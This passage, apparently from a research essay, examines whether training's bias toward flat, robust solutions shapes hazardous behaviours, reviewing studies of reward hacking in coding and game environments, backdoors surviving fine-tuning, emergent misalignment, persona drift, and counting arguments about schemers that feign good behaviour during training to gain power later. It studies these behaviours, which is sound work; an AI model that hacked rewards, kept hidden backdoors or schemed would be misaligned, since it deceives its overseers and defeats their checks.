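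Broader misalignment was much less consistent. The most misaligned models from the setting with hints had average misalignment scores of 4.0% to 6.4% across several tests. The highest score in any reported run was 14.8%, mostly because of one test in which the model could frame a colleague. Training directly rewarded the hack but not bad behaviour elsewhere, so a bias among equally good solutions could affect whether that other behaviour appears. The experiment doesn't show whether robustness played any part in these results.

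Models may also keep looking for shortcuts when none work. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models new problems in an environment where they could not obtain the answers. Nearly all the models still tried to find an existing solution, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that they learned this habit in earlier training environments where answers were available, which would explain why it persists without a reward. This inference is based on how the finished models behave, not on their training records.

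A model can score highly without cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, compared 12 models in text-based games with planted flaws and found that all of them cheated. Average hack rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. On average, models exploited bugs in the game code in 34.8% of cases but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 3.8%. Harder games generally led to more hacking. Telling the models not to hack reduced hacking but didn't stop it.

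The gene networks showed the same limit on second-order selection. When the highest fitness required bistability, evolution delayed it but did not prevent it. For reward hacking, the practical question is whether an honest solution can score as well as the hack. Fixing the flaw in the scoring would make that possible, but a bias toward robustness would not.

### Is the bias strong enough?

Noise and large steps push training toward flat solutions, but this effect is often weak or self-limiting. Nobody seems to have measured how it affects hazardous behaviours during the full training of a large language model, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

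Chen and colleagues suggest that the wide basins in large models may come partly from a bias toward flat minima. They also found that training a model to tolerate random weight noise made it forget less during later fine-tuning. So deliberately increasing robustness can protect a behaviour, presumably including a harmful one.

More training doesn't necessarily make existing behaviours more robust. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that the longer models are pretrained, the more they forget during fine-tuning. In one set of results, sharpness stayed roughly constant while the learning rate was constant and rose when the learning rate fell. Many training runs lower the learning rate toward the end, so models may lose some robustness then.

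A direct check didn't confirm this. The researchers pretrained a 3-billion-weight model for another 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the learning rate. Sharpness was similar in both runs and even fell slightly. They suspect the run was too short or that a change of training data affected it. The model had already trained for 3.8 million steps, so the extra 2,000 added only about 0.05%.

We can also look at what happens when engineers add a preference for flatness deliberately. Guo and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models complied with afterwards:

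| Model | 100 examples, ordinary | 100 examples, ASAM | 5,000 examples, ordinary | 5,000 examples, ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard version | 63.6% | 32.7% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen, most safety training | 67.5% | 24.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama, most safety training | 59.6% | 42.1% | 67.6% | 49.4% |

The benefit disappeared with more data in the standard Qwen model, shrank in the Qwen model with the most safety training, and stayed at about 18 percentage points in the Llama model. No model stayed close to its original level of safety. ASAM flattens the loss on the new task, which doesn't include refusal, so it may protect refusal only indirectly. An accidental bias toward flatness would have the same problem, because it also acts on the current training loss.

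If some hazardous solutions are robust, even a very strong bias toward robustness won't keep out every hazardous one. Suppose half of all high-scoring networks are harmless and robust, 40% are hazardous and fragile, and 10% are hazardous and robust. If training makes each fragile network a tenth as likely as each robust one, the hazardous share falls from 50% to 22%. If training removes every fragile network, 17% of those left are still hazardous. That figure would be 29% if half of the harmless networks were also fragile.

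### Can training build a robust version?

A hazardous behaviour can have both fragile and robust versions, as one-way switches did in Kikuchi's gene networks. Experiments show something similar in language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares backdoors that models learned from examples written by two teacher models. Both versions responded to the cue every time at first. Later fine-tuning erased the version taught by a Qwen model in four of five cases, but the version taught by a Kimi model survived with success rates of 54% to 77%. Testing the behaviour alone before this fine-tuning would therefore not have shown which version would last.

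Many backdoors were still easy to remove. Installing a new backdoor and then training it away also removed the older ones in 19 of 21 cases, even though the researchers hadn't targeted them. But repeated fine-tuning could leave behind mainly the robust versions, as evolution did with one-way switches.

Filtering is different from converting a fragile version of a behaviour into a robust one, which would require training to rebuild the behaviour within a single model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) comes closer to testing this conversion. It penalises changes in selected internal features during fine-tuning to reduce emergent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued. It may have returned by a route that bypassed the penalised features, but we don't know whether the new version was more robust to weight changes than the old one.

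Even without a bias toward robustness, gradient descent can restore a harmful behaviour each time other updates weaken it, if the training data keep rewarding it. A robust version needs restoring less often, so it might gradually replace a fragile one. To test this, researchers could save a model at several points during long training and measure how much weight noise the same behaviour tolerates at each point.

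### What would a one-way switch look like in a language model?

A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but each reply becomes part of the input for the next one, and this feedback could keep the model in a particular state. In a one-way switch, a cue would trigger a change of mode, such as a shift to a hostile persona. The change would continue after the cue had gone, and no ordinary later input would reverse it.

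A test would have to stop repeating the cue and also remove it from the conversation's text. Otherwise the model could still read the cue, and its behaviour might be a direct response to it. The test of the single self-exciting unit didn't need this precaution because the unit had no access to past inputs.

Roth and colleagues found something close to a one-way switch in a word-guessing game. They had three models each play 20 runs of ten games, remembering the earlier games in each run. The models often took several games to find a hidden file with the solution, but once a model had used such a file, it almost always did so again.

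However, the model could still cheat in every game, and the conversation recorded where to look, so it may simply have remembered a useful fact. The researchers could test whether it had entered a general cheating mode by removing the file and offering a different way to cheat.

#### Changes of persona

Personas can drift even when no one tries to manipulate the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far a model's internal activity moves from its usual assistant persona during simulated conversations. The largest shifts came in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding and writing conversations stayed within the normal range. One could test for hysteresis by steering a conversation from therapy back to coding and checking whether the activity returns to normal.

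Other conversations end in characteristic states. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on controversial topics. Each model's final replies landed in their own region, whatever the topic. A score comparing the distance to the nearest other model's region with the spread within the model's own region ranged from 1.5 to 4.1 across the models. When two different models debated, they moved toward each other's regions, though some moved much more than others.

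Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 observation that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the replies moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to spiritual or symbolic language.

These results are evidence of attractors but not of bistability. If a model always ends in the same region when it talks to itself, it behaves more like a monostable system.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent that played a character called Paul. The system-level instructions for the character were no longer in place, but the earlier conversation was. After an ordinary greeting, the agent talked about Paul as someone else, then seemed to return to the character when the user contradicted it. The change looks reversible, but this is only one incident, and apparently normal replies don't prove that the persona had fully recovered.

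Randomness in word choice also limits how long a mode can last. If a mode has a 95% chance of surviving each turn, it survives 20 turns in about 36% of conversations and 100 turns in fewer than 1%. It would look like a one-way switch in a short conversation but not in a very long one.

#### Switches that last through training

A similar test can use the training data as the input and the weights as the state. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. If the weights showed hysteresis, the second round of bad advice might have a different effect from the first.

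The model's apparent memory of earlier training was mostly a side effect of answer length. When the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, the model recovered after only about 40 good examples and then resisted the second round of bad advice. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again.

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. Models told to act evil didn't show the same link between harmful answers and distance from the training examples. A persona that appears during a conversation and a behaviour learned through fine-tuning may therefore need separate tests.

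None of these experiments measures how much the weights can change before a persistent persona stops persisting. A persona could recover well from contradictory messages and still depend on precise weights. It could also fade after a few turns but reappear reliably in thousands of copies of the model with slightly altered weights. If training favoured parameter robustness, only the first kind would be at a disadvantage.

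### Counting arguments

Arguments about whether training produces hazardous AIs often start from how many such AIs are possible. In the general form described in *counting arguments in ai safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies this to schemers, meaning AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power later. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well would help it survive training and pursue that goal afterwards. According to the strict version of the argument, schemers are therefore more numerous, so we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more convincing, in which the possibility deserves substantial weight because there seem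 to be many ways to become a schemer.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. For example, adding two four-digit numbers gives 100 million possible problems, with 19,999 possible answers to each. Of all the functions that solve 992 training problems, almost none would get even half of the remaining problems right. By this count, networks should fail on new problems, but trained networks solve many of them.

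They also answer the objection that networks might be unable to represent the bad functions. In an experiment they cite, Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training examples but do badly on others. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, while an ordinarily trained network reached 98.5% accuracy. The bad networks were often close to the good one in weight space, but ordinary training didn't end at them.

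Critics respond that the parallel argument counts functions, but training changes weights, and some functions occupy far more weight space than others. A simple rule for addition might occupy a much larger volume than a list of unrelated answers, even though each counts as one function. So the example refutes an argument that counts every function equally, but not one based on volume. Some critics agree that the strict argument fails because nobody has good reason to treat all goals as equally likely, and regard the hazy version as weak evidence.

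Another objection is that researchers spent years finding methods that avoid overfitting, so its absence today doesn't show that the original worry was foolish. We may not yet know which methods prevent scheming.

The two sides are therefore using different measures:

| Argument | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Strict version in Carlsmith | Goals that would lead to a high reward |
| Hazy version in Carlsmith | Ways to become a schemer, with no exact measure |
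| Overfitting argument in Belrose and Pope | Functions from inputs to outputs |
| Critics' reply | Settings of the weights, or programs with more weight on short ones |

Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right thing to count. If a "goal" is only a convenient description of a network's behaviour, training doesn't select a goal first and then build behaviour around it. Counting possible goals would then be little help in predicting which networks training finds. Carlsmith discusses volume, but also a separate advantage schemers might have, which is reachability. If schemer-like goals are common, one of them may lie close to where training starts. This could hold even if schemers had a small total volume.

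None of these measures shows how robust the solutions are. In the binary perceptron, nearly all solutions are isolated, yet successful algorithms find the rare clusters. In Mingard and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, volume predicted the results of training fairly well. Besides counting schemers, we would therefore need to estimate the volume they occupy at the same training loss and measure how easily weight changes turn them into something else, and nobody seems to have done either.

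Belrose and Pope give one reason to expect a bias against schemers. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it was no longer in training. Such a bias would also count against other behaviours that depend on a rare cue. But after training, the backdoors responded to their cues every time, so the bias can't prevent sharp switches that training rewards. It could matter more for switches that training neither rewards nor penalises.
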